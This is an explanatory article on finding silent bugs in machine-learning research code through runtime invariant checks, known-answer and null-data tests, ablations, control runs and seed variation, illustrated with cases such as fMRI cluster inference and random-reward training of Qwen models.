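TrainCheck records which functions a program calls and how the model's state changes. It generates candidate rules from general templates, keeps those that hold in the recorded runs, and works out when each one applies. For example, one rule is that an optimizer step must change the model's weights, and another is that copies of the same layer on different GPUs must stay identical.

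The second rule would have helped the developers of BLOOM-176B, a large open language model, in 2022. For certain layers, a bug in their optimizer limited gradient size on only one GPU, so the copies of those layers drifted apart. The loss looked normal, and the bug went unnoticed for ten days in a 384-GPU run. In a small reproduction, TrainCheck raised an alarm one update after the bug first took effect.

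Jiang, Zhou and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck caught 18 of them within one update. Tools that watched the loss, accuracy and similar signals caught a total of two. The broken rule pointed to the exact cause in ten of the 18 cases and close to the cause in the other eight. Of the two errors that TrainCheck missed, one stopped training early because of a miscounted number of steps, and the other damaged the saved copy of the model. Neither affected the parts of the program that TrainCheck tracks. Gwardys judged that tests run before training could catch only three of the 18 silent errors in TrainCheck's public collection, so watching the run itself adds a good deal.

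When TrainCheck learned its rules from five or six programs, its false-alarm rate was below 2% per rule, but it tests many rules at once. In one real case it reported 100 violations, 48 of them irrelevant. Many of the 48 arose only because the model lacked a function that the example models used. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues found such alarms easy to dismiss.

The rules also cover only behavior that appears in the examples. Only one of the 15 available tutorials for the training library DeepSpeed trained a mixture-of-experts model, so randomly chosen examples would seldom yield a rule about experts. If all the "good" runs contain the same bug, TrainCheck may learn the bug as a rule.

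### Errors A, D and E

To look for error A, the researcher can run one statement through the model with a second library, save each layer's output, and compare these outputs with the stored activations. If the error is present, the stored activations will match the output of the layer below the intended one, apart from rounding. This shows where the fault is, provided the researcher allows for any difference in how the libraries number their layers.

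For error D, the best check is to compare the exact tokens the baseline software sends to the model with the tokens the model's official chat template produces. Wen and colleagues compare every row of their training data this way. They found most of their 12 problems with templates and similar formatting before any training started.

A metamorphic test is enough to catch error E. The researcher multiplies the regularisation strength by 1,000 and refits the probe with the same seed. The weights should shrink sharply. If they are the same to the last digit, the program never used the setting.

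## What do tests on data with a known answer reveal?

In a known-answer test, the researcher builds the data so that the correct result is known before the run, whereas in a metamorphic test the researcher knows only how the output should change. For example, nobody knows what accuracy the probe should reach on real activations, but the researcher can calculate the best possible accuracy on artificial activations generated so that a single number separates true statements from false ones.

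### Planting an effect

The most direct test is to add an effect of known size to the data and check that the pipeline recovers it. For the probe experiment, the steps could be as follows.

1. Generate 12,000 artificial statements. Each gets a random label and, in place of its activations, 50 random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Plant the effect by adding an amount δ to the first number if the label is "true" and subtracting δ if it is "false".
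3. Calculate the answer. The best rule is to call a statement true if its first number is positive. This rule is right with probability Φ(δ), the chance that a standard normal variable falls below δ. For δ = 1, that is 84%.
4. Run the rest of the pipeline, training the probe on 10,000 statements and testing it on 2,000.
5. Compare the scores. Chance moves a score on 2,000 statements by about 0.8 points either way, so a correct pipeline should almost always land between 82% and 86%.
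6. Repeat with other values of δ. The score should be about 69% for δ = 0.5 and 98% for δ = 2.

When the correct score is known, a score that is too high is as much a sign of a bug as one that is too low. The score drops to 50% if the code pairs each label with the activations of the next statement, and rises to 100% if the label is accidentally included in the probe's inputs. Even the 91% that looked fine on the real data would prove that something was wrong here. A test of this kind exposed the mistake in the rewritten bayesm package, which had gone unnoticed because the package's results agreed with the old program's.

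The test covers only the stages that the artificial data passes through. Artificial activations bypass the language model, so they can't reveal error A, where the code saves the wrong layer. To test that stage, the researcher can replace the model with a stub, a dummy program in which each layer outputs its own number. If the specification names layer 14, the saved file should contain only 14s, but error A would fill it with 13s. This test catches the error if it was a typo. If the author misunderstood how the library numbers its layers, the stub will probably have the same wrong numbering, and the file will still contain only 14s.

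### Data with nothing to find

Null data contains no effect. A researcher can make it from random numbers or take real data in which the effect cannot exist. Suppose a pipeline tests whether the probe beats the baseline, with a stated error rate of 5%. Even correct code should then report a false positive in 5% of null runs, so a single run reveals little. The researcher has to run the pipeline on many null datasets and count the positives.

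If the true error rate is p, the chance of at least k positives in n independent runs is

P(at least k) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. Suppose a bug has raised the error rate to 20%. With 20 null runs, a correct pipeline gives one positive on average and the faulty one gives four. If the researcher raises an alarm at four or more, the chance of catching the fault is only 59%, and the false-alarm rate is 1.6%. With 100 runs and an alarm at 11 or more, the chance of catching it is over 99%, with slightly fewer false alarms.

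| Null runs | Alarm at | False alarms (true rate 5%) | Faults caught (true rate 10%) | Faults caught (true rate 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 or more | 1.6% | 13% | 59% |
| 100 | 11 or more | 1.1% | 42% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 67 or more | 1.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Detecting smaller faults takes far more runs. A test of 100 runs would more often than not miss a bug that doubles the error rate from 5% to 10%.

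### Brain scans without a task

Functional MRI records brain activity in small cubes of tissue called voxels. Researchers often look for clusters of neighbouring voxels that all respond to a task, and their software calculates how large a cluster must be for chance to be an unlikely explanation. *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2015) used null data to test this calculation in the three most common packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI.

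One study analysed scans of 396 healthy people resting in the scanner as if they had been performing a task, for example alternating ten seconds of activity with ten seconds of rest. For each combination of settings, the researchers drew 1,000 random groups of 20 or 40 people and counted how many analyses found anything significant. The stated error rate was 5%, so a correct method should have found something significant in about 3.6% to 6.4% of the analyses.

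Tests of single voxels gave false positives in 5% of analyses or less, while tests of clusters gave them in up to 60%. *Cluster failure* (2016), the journal version of the study, covers 3 million analyses and reaches the same conclusion about both kinds of test. The problem also affected real task data. For one cluster, FSL's standard method gave a p-value of 0.018, which would normally count as significant. A permutation test, which shuffles the data many times to see how large clusters get by chance, gave 0.249.

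Eklund and colleagues could not identify the cause from the error rates alone. They had to measure several intermediate quantities, including how strongly the signal in one voxel correlated with the signal some distance away. The packages assumed that this correlation falls off in a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve. In the scans it persisted over longer distances, so large clusters arose by chance more often than they would under that assumption. This fault is in the design of the standard method, so code that implemented the method perfectly would still have had it.

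While testing the packages, they also found an ordinary bug that had been in AFNI for 15 years. AFNI's 3dClustSim program generates its own null data. It fills a brain-shaped volume with random noise, smooths it, rescales it to a variance of 1, and records how large the clusters are. Smoothing weakened the noise near the edges, so the program underestimated the variance when it rescaled the noise, and clusters hardly ever formed near the edges. This made the reported p-values too low. AFNI's developers fixed the bug in May 2015. In one example, the fix raised the cluster size needed for significance by only 15%, so the bug explained only part of AFNI's excess false positives.

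Earlier researchers had mostly validated such methods on simulated data. Software that assumes noise has a Gaussian correlation will pass a test on noise simulated with that correlation. Real resting scans exposed the fault because their noise had not been generated to match the software's assumption.

A drawback of using real data is that people can dispute whether it is null. In a 2017 editorial, Slotnick objected that resting scans could not serve as null data for task studies. Nichols, Eklund and Knutsson (2017) replied in *A defense of using resting state fMRI as null data* that stray thoughts would matter only if they occurred at the same moments in different people. They added that four different pretend tasks had given comparable error rates. However, the 2015 version of the study reports that the choice of pretend task significantly affected the rate. In *Cluster failure revisited*,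 Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) tried further task designs and still found inflated rates.

The comparisons between two groups are harder to dispute. Eklund and colleagues assigned people to the groups at random, so there was no real difference to find, whatever the people were thinking about. The permutation test's false positive rate stayed close to 5% in all of these comparisons, which suggests that the errors came from the packages and not the data. For tests of a single group, the permutation test was valid in only 60% of cases.

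Null data can also make a method look better than it is. FLAME1, one of FSL's methods, often had an error rate below 5%. It estimates how much the response to the task varies from person to person, and never lets that estimate go below zero. Nobody in the resting scans had any response, so the true variation was zero and any error in the estimate made it too high, which made the test cautious. In a real task, people respond differently, so the low error rate may not carry over.

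### Ranks from simulated data

Many analyses also report how uncertain an estimate is, and a program can get the estimate right but the uncertainty wrong. Simulation-based calibration tests both in Bayesian programs. A Bayesian program starts from a prior, a distribution of plausible values before seeing the data, and returns a posterior, the distribution after seeing it. For example, it might estimate a model's true accuracy from the model's answers to 100 questions.

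1. Draw a "true" accuracy from the prior, say 0.73.
2. Simulate 100 answers from a model with that accuracy.
3. Give the answers to the program and draw nine values from the posterior it returns.
4. Record the rank of the true value, which is the number of draws below 0.73. It can be anything from 0 to 9.
5. Repeat all this 1,000 times and count how often each rank occurs.

If the program is correct, then for any given set of answers the true value and the nine draws come from the same distribution, so the true value is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. Each rank should therefore occur 100 times, give or take 10 or so.

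Suppose a loading bug makes the program read every answer twice. The program behaves as if it had 200 answers, so its posterior is too narrow by a factor of about √2, and the true value falls outside the nine draws too often. Ranks 0 and 9 each occur about 170 times instead of 100. The estimated accuracy hardly changes, so a planted effect might not have exposed this bug. If the posterior is instead too wide, the middle ranks occur too often, and if the estimates are consistently too high, the low ranks do.

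This test misses a program that ignores the answers and returns the prior every time. The true value also came from the prior, so all ranks will still be equally common. A planted effect would reveal the fault, because the program would give the same estimate for a model with an accuracy of 0.2 as for one with 0.9.

### An equation built around its answer

Programs that simulate heat or air flow solve differential equations, most of which have no solution that anyone can write down. In the method of manufactured solutions, the researcher chooses a solution first and then works out which equation it solves.

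Suppose a program solves u″(x) − 3u(x) = s(x), where the user supplies the source term s. To test it, a researcher chooses the solution u(x) = sin x. The second derivative of sin x is −sin x, so s(x) must be −sin x − 3 sin x = −4 sin x. The researcher gives the program this source term and the values of sin x at the boundaries, and the program should return sin x.

It will not return exactly sin x, because it calculates u only at points on a grid a distance h apart. The researcher therefore checks how fast the error shrinks as the grid gets finer. If the error is roughly proportional to hᵖ, then p is called the order of accuracy, and

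p = log₂(error with spacing h ÷ error with spacing h/2)

For a second-order method, each halving of h should divide the error by four, for example from 0.0400 to 0.0100 and then 0.0025. If a bug at the boundary reduces the method to first order, the sequence might be 0.0400, 0.0200, 0.0100. These errors are small enough to look harmless, but each halving of h only halves them. If the code has 2 where the equation has 3, the error stops shrinking.

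*Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (Salari and Knupp, 2000) reports blind tests of the method on deliberately altered code. It concludes that the method can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy, but misses some other mistakes. For example, a mistake that only makes the program slower leaves the order unchanged.

The chosen solution should exercise every term of the equation. With u(x) = 2x, the second derivative is zero everywhere, so a program that multiplied u″ by the wrong constant would still pass. The solution need not be physically realistic, because the code handles an artificial problem the same way as any other.

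Roache (1998), in *Verification of Codes and Calculations*, concludes from tests of this kind that reading the code is "neither necessary nor sufficient for verification", and that only "strange coding", such as a limit on some parameter that the tests never reached, could invalidate the result. That is a reasonable claim about whether a program solves its equations correctly. Roache treats whether they are the right equations as a separate question, which the tests can't answer. A verified program can still give a poor answer to a new problem if the grid is too coarse.

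### What a single batch can show

Some outcomes are predictable for almost any neural network and any data. Gwardys's tool torchtest2 runs 18 checks for such outcomes on a single batch before training starts, usually in about a second.

One check compares the loss before training with its expected value. An untrained classifier with C classes should give each class a probability of about 1/C. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, so it should start near ln C, which is 2.3 for ten classes and 0.69 for two. A much higher value means the untrained model gives some classes much more probability than others. Two well-known image classifiers, EfficientNet and MNASNet, started at two to six times ln C when set up for ten classes.

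Another check is whether the loss falls to a tenth of its initial value when the model is trained on one batch. A working model should pass, because it has only a few examples to memorise. A third check is the metamorphic test of whether one example in a batch affects another. This test found the bug in GCViT, where the code copied each image's summary in the wrong order and so passed it to parts of other images.

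The tool also checks that every input affects the output. Three models in the Hugging Face library (YOSO, MRA and CPM-Ant) failed because they did not use the attention mask, the input that marks which tokens are padding. Their predictions therefore changed with the amount of padding.

Programmers often advise checking that a model can memorise one batch. On the 191 unseen models, this check alone caught 22% of the injected bugs, compared with 78% for the whole tool. Examples from the 103 models used to develop the tool show why.

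| Injected bug | Caught by torchtest2 | Caught by memorising one batch |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of zero | 96% | 89% |
| Gradients that are not valid numbers | 96% | 98% |
| Layer defined but never used | 96% | 0% |
| Half of an input's features ignored | 96% | 8% |
| "Frozen" layer that still trains | 89% | 0% |
| Examples mixed together within the batch | 65% | 0% |
| Random dropout left on after training | 3% | 0% |

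Most of these bugs don't stop the loss from falling, so the model can still memorise a batch. The figure for dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, is low partly because the tool gives randomness after training a warning rather than a failure, since some authors intend it. Counting new warnings raises the figure from 3% to 73%. But the tool also gave 23% of the healthy unseen models a warning or a failure, so a warning that appears after a code change is more informative than one that was always there.

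As a control, Gwardys also injected a "bug" that did nothing into 190 unseen models, and the tool raised no new alarms on any of them. Across three seeds, 14 supposedly healthy unseen models failed at least once. Eight of these failures were correct, though some of the models behaved that way by design. Five were false alarms, and one came from the reduced settings that Gwardys had used.

The tool flagged three of the nine silent bugs among the 28 Stack Overflow cases, which is a better result than three of 28 suggests. Of the other 19 cases, 13 crash the program, so nobody needs a tool to notice them, and six were questions rather than bugs. The six silent bugs it missed were in code around the model. In one, the code shuffled inputs and labels separately, and in another it calculated accuracy from arrays whose shapes did not match. A planted effect would probably expose both of these, because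 the final score would differ from the score calculated in advance.

The 15 TrainCheck errors that the tool could not detect also occurred outside the model, in places such as compilers, the training loop and data transfers between GPUs. Gwardys reproduced two of the other three, and the tool gave a warning for both.

By contrast, the tool flagged all 20 of the "realistic" bugs that Gwardys wrote by hand. Gwardys acknowledges that this may bias the result. Someone who designs a check and also invents the bugs to test it will tend to think of the same faults both times.

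### Faults in the built data

Artificial data may lack the feature that triggers a fault. Gwardys tested torchtest2 on randomly generated networks before trying it on real models, and it also passed its own test suite. It then wrongly failed 21 of the 103 healthy real models. For example, designers often set some layers to zero at the start of training, and the tool reported that inputs behind these layers had no effect. Gwardys found seven such problems, none of which had appeared in the random networks. After repairs, the tool still failed four of the 103 models. It failed none of 600 random networks, so testing on those alone would have understated its false-alarm rate.

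The known answer can also be wrong. Roache lists coding the benchmark case as a source of error and says that exact solutions are often harder to program than approximate ones. In brain imaging, Bansal and Peterson reported in 2018 that random field theory, the mathematics behind the cluster tests in SPM and FSL, gave the wrong number of clusters even for simple simulated noise. Davenport and Nichols (2022), in *The expected behaviour of random fields in high dimensions*, repeated the simulations with their own code and found that the theory predicted the number correctly. They attribute the earlier result to errors in the simulation code. When a known-answer test fails, the bug may therefore be in either the pipeline or the program that built the data.

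### Near-duplicates and the letter N again

The planted effect does not expose error B, where near-duplicates appear in both the training and test sets. All 12,000 artificial statements are different, so a random split leaks nothing and the probe scores the expected 84%. The researcher could add near-duplicates to the artificial data, but anyone who thought to do that would probably have searched the real file for them already.

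Null data made from the real activations looks more promising, but shuffling the labels can miss a leak between paraphrases. When the labels are random, there is nothing to learn, so a probe that scores well above 50% must be getting the answers through a leak. Ordinary shuffling gives "Paris is the capital of France" and "The capital of France is Paris" separate labels, which agree only about half the time. Memorising the first statement's label then doesn't help with the second, so the probe scores about 50% despite the leak.

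Shuffling the labels exposes the duplicates only if both copies get the same shuffled label. Suppose 30% of the test statements have a near-duplicate in the training set, and the probe has enough weights to memorise the labels of all those duplicates. It gets that 30% right and guesses the rest, so it scores 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 50% = 65%. Guessing alone would almost never score that high on 2,000 test statements.

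The researcher can do this without a list of duplicates by computing each label from the statement's words. The code sorts the words alphabetically and applies a hash function, which turns any text into an effectively random number. It labels the statement "true" if the number is even. The two statements about Paris contain the same words, so they get the same label. "Paris is France's capital" contains different words, so its label will match theirs only by chance.

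Whether known-answer data reveals error C depends on who builds the data. If the pipeline's author thinks that N means "no" and builds a test file with 100 statements marked T, 100 marked F and 50 marked N, the author will expect the pipeline to count 150 false statements, and it does. Someone who had read in the dataset's documentation that N means "not verified" would expect 100 and find the error on the first run. The same problem arises when a coding agent writes both the pipeline and its tests. Someone who has not seen the code should work out the expected answers from the documentation.

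## What can ablations and control runs say about the code?

Researchers can also learn about a pipeline by running it on the real data with something missing. An ablation is a run with one component removed or switched off. A control run keeps every component but replaces an input that should matter, such as the labels, with a meaningless one.

Researchers usually run ablations to find out which part of a method produces a gain. If the probe's accuracy falls from 91% to 85% without rescaling, they credit rescaling with six points. The same run also checks the code, because switching off a component that the program never uses would change nothing. For this check, whether accuracy changes matters much more than how much it changes.

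### Reading the result of an ablation

With a fixed seed and no other randomness, removing a working component almost always changes the result somewhere. A result identical to the last digit therefore suggests that the switch for removing the component does nothing. As with a reimplementation, the researcher should compare the probe's weights as well as its accuracy.

The researcher should first run the full pipeline twice, unchanged. If the results differ slightly, an ablation whose switch does nothing will also give slightly different results, and the component will seem to have a small effect. A useless component can also seem to matter if it draws random numbers, because removing it changes the random numbers that later steps receive.

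Sometimes a gain remains after researchers remove its supposed cause. Suppose a researcher believes that filtering out badly labelled statements raised accuracy from 87% to 91%, but accuracy is still 91% without the filter. Either something else produced the gain, or the code is wrong and the "unfiltered" run still uses the filtered file.

Conversely, if performance collapses after the researcher removes something that should be irrelevant, that suggests a hidden connection in the code. For example, if accuracy drops to 60% when the researcher deletes a function that prints progress messages, that function probably also did something else, such as switching off the random dropout used in training.

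### When removing a part changes nothing

If an ablation barely changes the score, the component may have a bug, another component may do the same job, or the effect may be too small to see. Comparing the trained weights with and without the component helps separate these explanations, because the weights are identical if the ablation switch does nothing but usually differ if the component is redundant. Small effects are harder to identify because, with 2,000 test statements, chance moves a score near 91% by about 0.6 points. A real effect of half a point is therefore easy to miss without more runs.

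A serious bug can also have a small effect. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic grading, describes an experiment that trained the model Qwen2.5-7B by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. With correct rewards, its score on a standard test rose from 4.82% to 75.85%. When the experimenters reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, it reached 72.02%, so a bug that corrupted that many rewards would have lowered the score by less than four points. When they reversed the rewards for half the questions, the rewards carried no information and the model learned nothing. A control that removes all the information from an input is therefore a much more sensitive test than one that removes some of it.

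### Two parts that do the same job

Removing one part at a time can miss components that compensate for each other. Suppose the probe's program has two safeguards against memorising the training set: regularisation, which works in this example, and early stopping, which ends training when the score on some held-back statements stops rising.

| | With early stopping | Without early stopping |
|---|---|---|
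| With regularisation | 91.0% | 90.8% |
| Without regularisation | 90.9% | 83.0% |

Removing both safeguards worsens the result by 8.0 points, but removing either alone worsens it by at most 0.2, so a researcher who ran only the single ablations would conclude that neither matters. The fourth run, which removes both, also helps to distinguish redundancy from a bug. If the program ignored the regularisation setting, removing both safeguards would give the same result as removing only the other one.

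The number of runs grows quickly when ablations cover pairs of components as well as single ones. For a pipeline with ten components, removing each one separately takes 11 runs, including one of the full pipeline, and removing every pair as well brings the total to 56.

In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) ran a two-by-two experiment on two bugs in popular training software. The software processes each batch of examples in small pieces and should add up the gradients from all of them. One bug, in the library DeepSpeed, passed only the first piece's gradients to the optimizer when it ran on the CPU. The other averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged the results, which gave too much weight to words in short answers. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on worked solutions three times for each combination of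 bugs present or fixed, and averaged its scores on six tests.

| | Averaging bug present | Averaging bug fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer bug present | 48.3 | 49.1 |
| Optimizer bug fixed | 53.4 | 54.0 |

These bugs hardly interacted. Fixing the averaging added 0.8 points with the optimizer bug present and 0.6 points without it. On one of the six tests, the same fix seemed to lower the score by 0.4 points with the optimizer bug present and raise it by 1.1 points without it, but scores on that test varied by about a point between runs, so the reversal may be chance. The bugs were easier to tell apart in the loss curves, because the optimizer bug shifted the average loss and the averaging bug made the loss jumpy.

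### Replacing an input with noise

Unlike a run on null data, a control run uses mostly real inputs. The researcher could try three controls in the probe experiment.

| Control run | Expected result | A possible reason for a different result |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the training labels but keep the real test labels | About 50% | The program loads an old probe from disk instead of training a new one |
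| Take the activations from a language model with random weights | Well below 91% | The probe relies on the words, not on anything the model learned |
| Push the activations in a random direction | The model's answers hardly change | Any push of that size changes the answers |

The last of these, a placebo intervention, would be useful if the researcher claimed that adding the probe's "truth" direction to the activations makes the model answer "true" more often. The random direction should have the same length as the "truth" direction, so that the two differ only in where they point.

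It also helps to have a run with no intervention. *TR-ICRL* (2026) presents a method in which a model reconsiders its answers after reading feedback on how well it did. When the researchers made the feedback meaningless, Qwen2.5-7B generally scored lower than with real feedback, but still higher than without the procedure. If they had compared the full method only with the plain model, they would have attributed the whole gain to the content of the feedback, when some of it came from the prompt to think again.

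Controls with random weights go back to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), which tested whether images meant to explain a model's predictions changed when the model's weights were randomized. The result of such a control can depend on the task. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation among the methods that originally failed, but *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that it passed on images with several objects.

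### Random rewards that raised scores

In reinforcement learning for mathematics, a program normally gives a correct answer a reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0. In a well-known set of control runs, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced this rule with several worse ones and kept the rest of the training the same. Before this training, the main model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

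| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| An answer that matched a wrong label | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, yet they produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. The 29.1-point gain from correct rewards is therefore weak evidence that the model learned from being told which answers were right. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse under random rewards, so a researcher who ran the control only on those models would have seen nothing odd.

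The code might have been changing the model regardless of the rewards. Shao and colleagues tested this by giving every answer a reward of 0, which should make every update zero, and the score did not change. Rewarding answers at random, with probabilities from 0.1% to 70%, raised the score by 15 to 20 points in every case. The zero-reward run is an easy and useful check, but it could not have exposed a bug that let correct answers influence the supposedly random rewards.

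### The dispute over the cause

The training algorithm, GRPO, generates a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If the rewards are random, increases and decreases in any given answer's probability should cancel out over time. Shao and colleagues suggested that clipping upsets this balance. Clipping limits how much a token's probability can grow in one round, typically to 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 50% can rise by ten percentage points, but one with a probability of 1% can rise by only 0.2, which favours what the model already tends to do.

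Before training with random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. The training raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Making every answer begin with a sentence about using Python raised the score by 15.0 points without any training.

Ablating clipping should have tested the explanation, but different groups got opposite results. Shao and colleagues saw the gain with clipping but could not reliably reproduce it without clipping, when the model improved on some seeds and got worse on others. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that the same model often improved without clipping and could get worse with it. They also calculated that the ordinary part of each update was at least 17 times as large as the part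 due to clipping. Clipping could still explain the gain, because the ordinary part averages to zero under random rewards, while a small steady bias can add up. Shao and colleagues still gave clipping as the explanation in their revised abstract of February 2026.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested algorithms by training with random rewards. Two algorithms whose updates follow the theory more closely left the model's performance roughly unchanged, as they should. GRPO improved the model with one seed and made it worse with another. If the seed matters that much, a handful of runs with and without clipping can't establish the effect of clipping.

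Other researchers looked for the cause in the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word. Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8%. Qwen completed none on a test released later, so it had almost certainly already seen the MATH-500 problems. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards improved it steadily. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the effect to memorised answers, but it counts a problem as leaked if the model got it right only after training, which assumes part of what the paper sets out to explain.

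A training method can look effective when it only teaches the model to cope with a badly formatted test, and this may explain some of the gain in mathematics scores. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template lowered the untrained model's score, and that much of the apparent gain only brought the model back to what it could do without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers, including this one, with official or standardised results and found that most were far too low.

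Contamination and formatting are good explanations of much of what happened with Qwen on MATH-500, but they don't explain every gain from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated new arithmetic problems and still found large gains from random rewards in some runs of OLMo-2. They compared a version of the model from the end of its general training with one from slightly later, after it had begun a phase with more specialised data. They trained both versions on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average over 16 runs and the earlier one gained 2.9.

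Mao and colleagues also ran a placebo control in which they replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%, though that run was not typical. No run ever scored above 23% when they removed the instruction. This contrast suggests that the instruction was enough to bring out an ability the model already had.

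After more than a year of work, researchers know that the gain did not require correct rewards, but they still disagree about what was sufficient to produce it. A surprising result from a control run can rule out a simple explanation without showing whether the fault is in the code, the algorithm, the model or the test. The control was still well worth running, and the lay summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends runs with meaningless rewards as a standard diagnostic.

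### Features in an untrained model

Controls with random weights have caused similar problems for sparse autoencoders. These networks represent a model's activations as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands, and researchers hope each feature matches a concept. To score a feature, a language model describes the text that activates it, then uses the description to predict where else the feature should activate.

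*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on the Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to ones trained on copies of those models with random weights. For the largest model, the automated interpretability scores from the trained and random versions overlapped, although the random version could not have learned any concepts. The scores differed more for the smallest models.

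This could have been a bug in the scoring program, such as one that gave every feature a high score, but a second control by Heap and colleagues makes that unlikely. They fed the trained model fresh random numbers each time a token occurred, so no token had a consistent meaning, and the scores fell almost to chance. The random models' features were probably easy to describe because they tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens. In the trained models, features from later layers responded to a wider range, but the standard scores did not show this difference.

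Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a real trained model but kept parts of the autoencoder at or near their random starting values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at picking out known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 at making targeted changes to the model. Here too, the code may have worked correctly, and the mistake was to take a high score as proof that the autoencoder had found the model's real features.

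The same control could help find error B in the probe experiment, the near-duplicates shared by the training and test sets. If the probe scores 80% on activations from a model with random weights, it must be using the wording of the statements. That is a good reason to search for duplicates, although words such as "never" that appear mostly in false statements could produce the same score.

### Errors that every run shares

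Like any comparison, an ablation can't reveal an error that both sides share. If the probe experiment counts unverified statements as false (error C), it does so both with and without regularisation.

An error shared by every method in a comparison can still change the ranking, because it can hurt some methods much more than others. *Faster and Better?* (2026) repaired such errors in benchmarks that researchers use to compare robot-control models with faster versions of them. On one set of tasks, the repairs raised the original, slower model's success rate from 0.4% to 53.2% and moved it from last place to first.

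### Can models choose the right ablations?

Coding agents can run ablations with little effort, but someone has to decide what to remove. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) tests whether language models choose the same ablations as researchers. In one task, a model reads a paper up to its description of the method and proposes five ablations, which a panel of models compares with those in the paper. In another, it reads a full submission and proposes two missing ablations, which the panel compares with those reviewers requested.

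The best model, GPT-5.4, found 45% of the ablations on average across the two tasks, and about a third of its proposals matched one. On the first task, ten doctoral students scored 0.66 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.43 on a measure that combines the share of ablations found with the share of proposals that matched. Good proposals that the original researchers never ran explain little of the gap. Of 105 proposals that Abramovich and Chechik examined, 58 matched the paper and only seven of the others were valuable.

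The models were better at proposing to remove a component than at proposing a sensible replacement. That weakness matters less for checking code, because an agent can find settings that have no effect by changing each one in the configuration file in turn. The benchmark did not measure whether models choose ablations that expose bugs. Recognising a suspicious result is a separate skill from choosing which ablation to run.

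### Errors E and D

An ablation reveals error E immediately, for the same reason the metamorphic test did. Setting the regularisation strength to zero leaves the probe's weights exactly the same.

No ablation of the probe can reveal error D, the missing chat template in the baseline. Removing the rescaling, the regularisation or half the training data may change the probe's score, but it doesn't affect the code that runs the baseline, so the baseline's score stays at 84%. If the template would raise that score to 90%, the real gap between probe and baseline is one point, but even a long table of careful ablations would still show seven.

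Several papers proposed ways of mixing training on worked solutions with reinforcement learning, and reported that these beat doing one after the other. Limozin and colleagues found bugs that affected this comparison. One, in the optimizer, affected the baselines of several of these papers but not the new methods, which ran on different software, so removing parts from the new methods could not have exposed it. With the bugs fixed and well-chosen training settings, the ordinary two-stage procedure averaged 57.0 on six mathematics tests, while the best reported average for a new method was 53.2.

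To find error D, the researcher has to vary the baseline too, for example by running it with and without the chat template. If the change in formatting alone raised the score by six points, the 84% understated what the model could answer.

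## What does changing the random seed reveal?

Unlike an ablation, a seed test keeps the whole pipeline and changes only the random seed. Runs with different seeds show how much of a result could be due to chance. They can also reveal that the code handling randomness has a bug or that training sometimes fails.

### What a seed controls

A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers that a program uses to set a network's initial weights, shuffle the training data, split off a test set and sample a model's answers. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out that setting a seed is not enough by itself to make a result repeatable. A Python script may draw from several random number generators, and if a researcher seeds only one, the others can still vary between runs.

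A random seed does not control the order in which a GPU adds numbers or how a company's server handles a request, so runs can differ even when the seed is fixed. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents at temperature zero, where a language model always picks its most probable next token, so its output should not be random. Two runs on one task wrote the same 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, put its patch in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched a whole folder and succeeded.

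Running an experiment with three seeds can test quite different things, depending on what the seed changes. In *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026), the seed changed the order of the training data and the sampling of answers, but every run started from the same model. In *LODESTAR* (2026), which trains a system for choosing answers to questions, each seed produced new training data while the test data stayed fixed. Neither test shows how much the score depends on which examples are in the test set.

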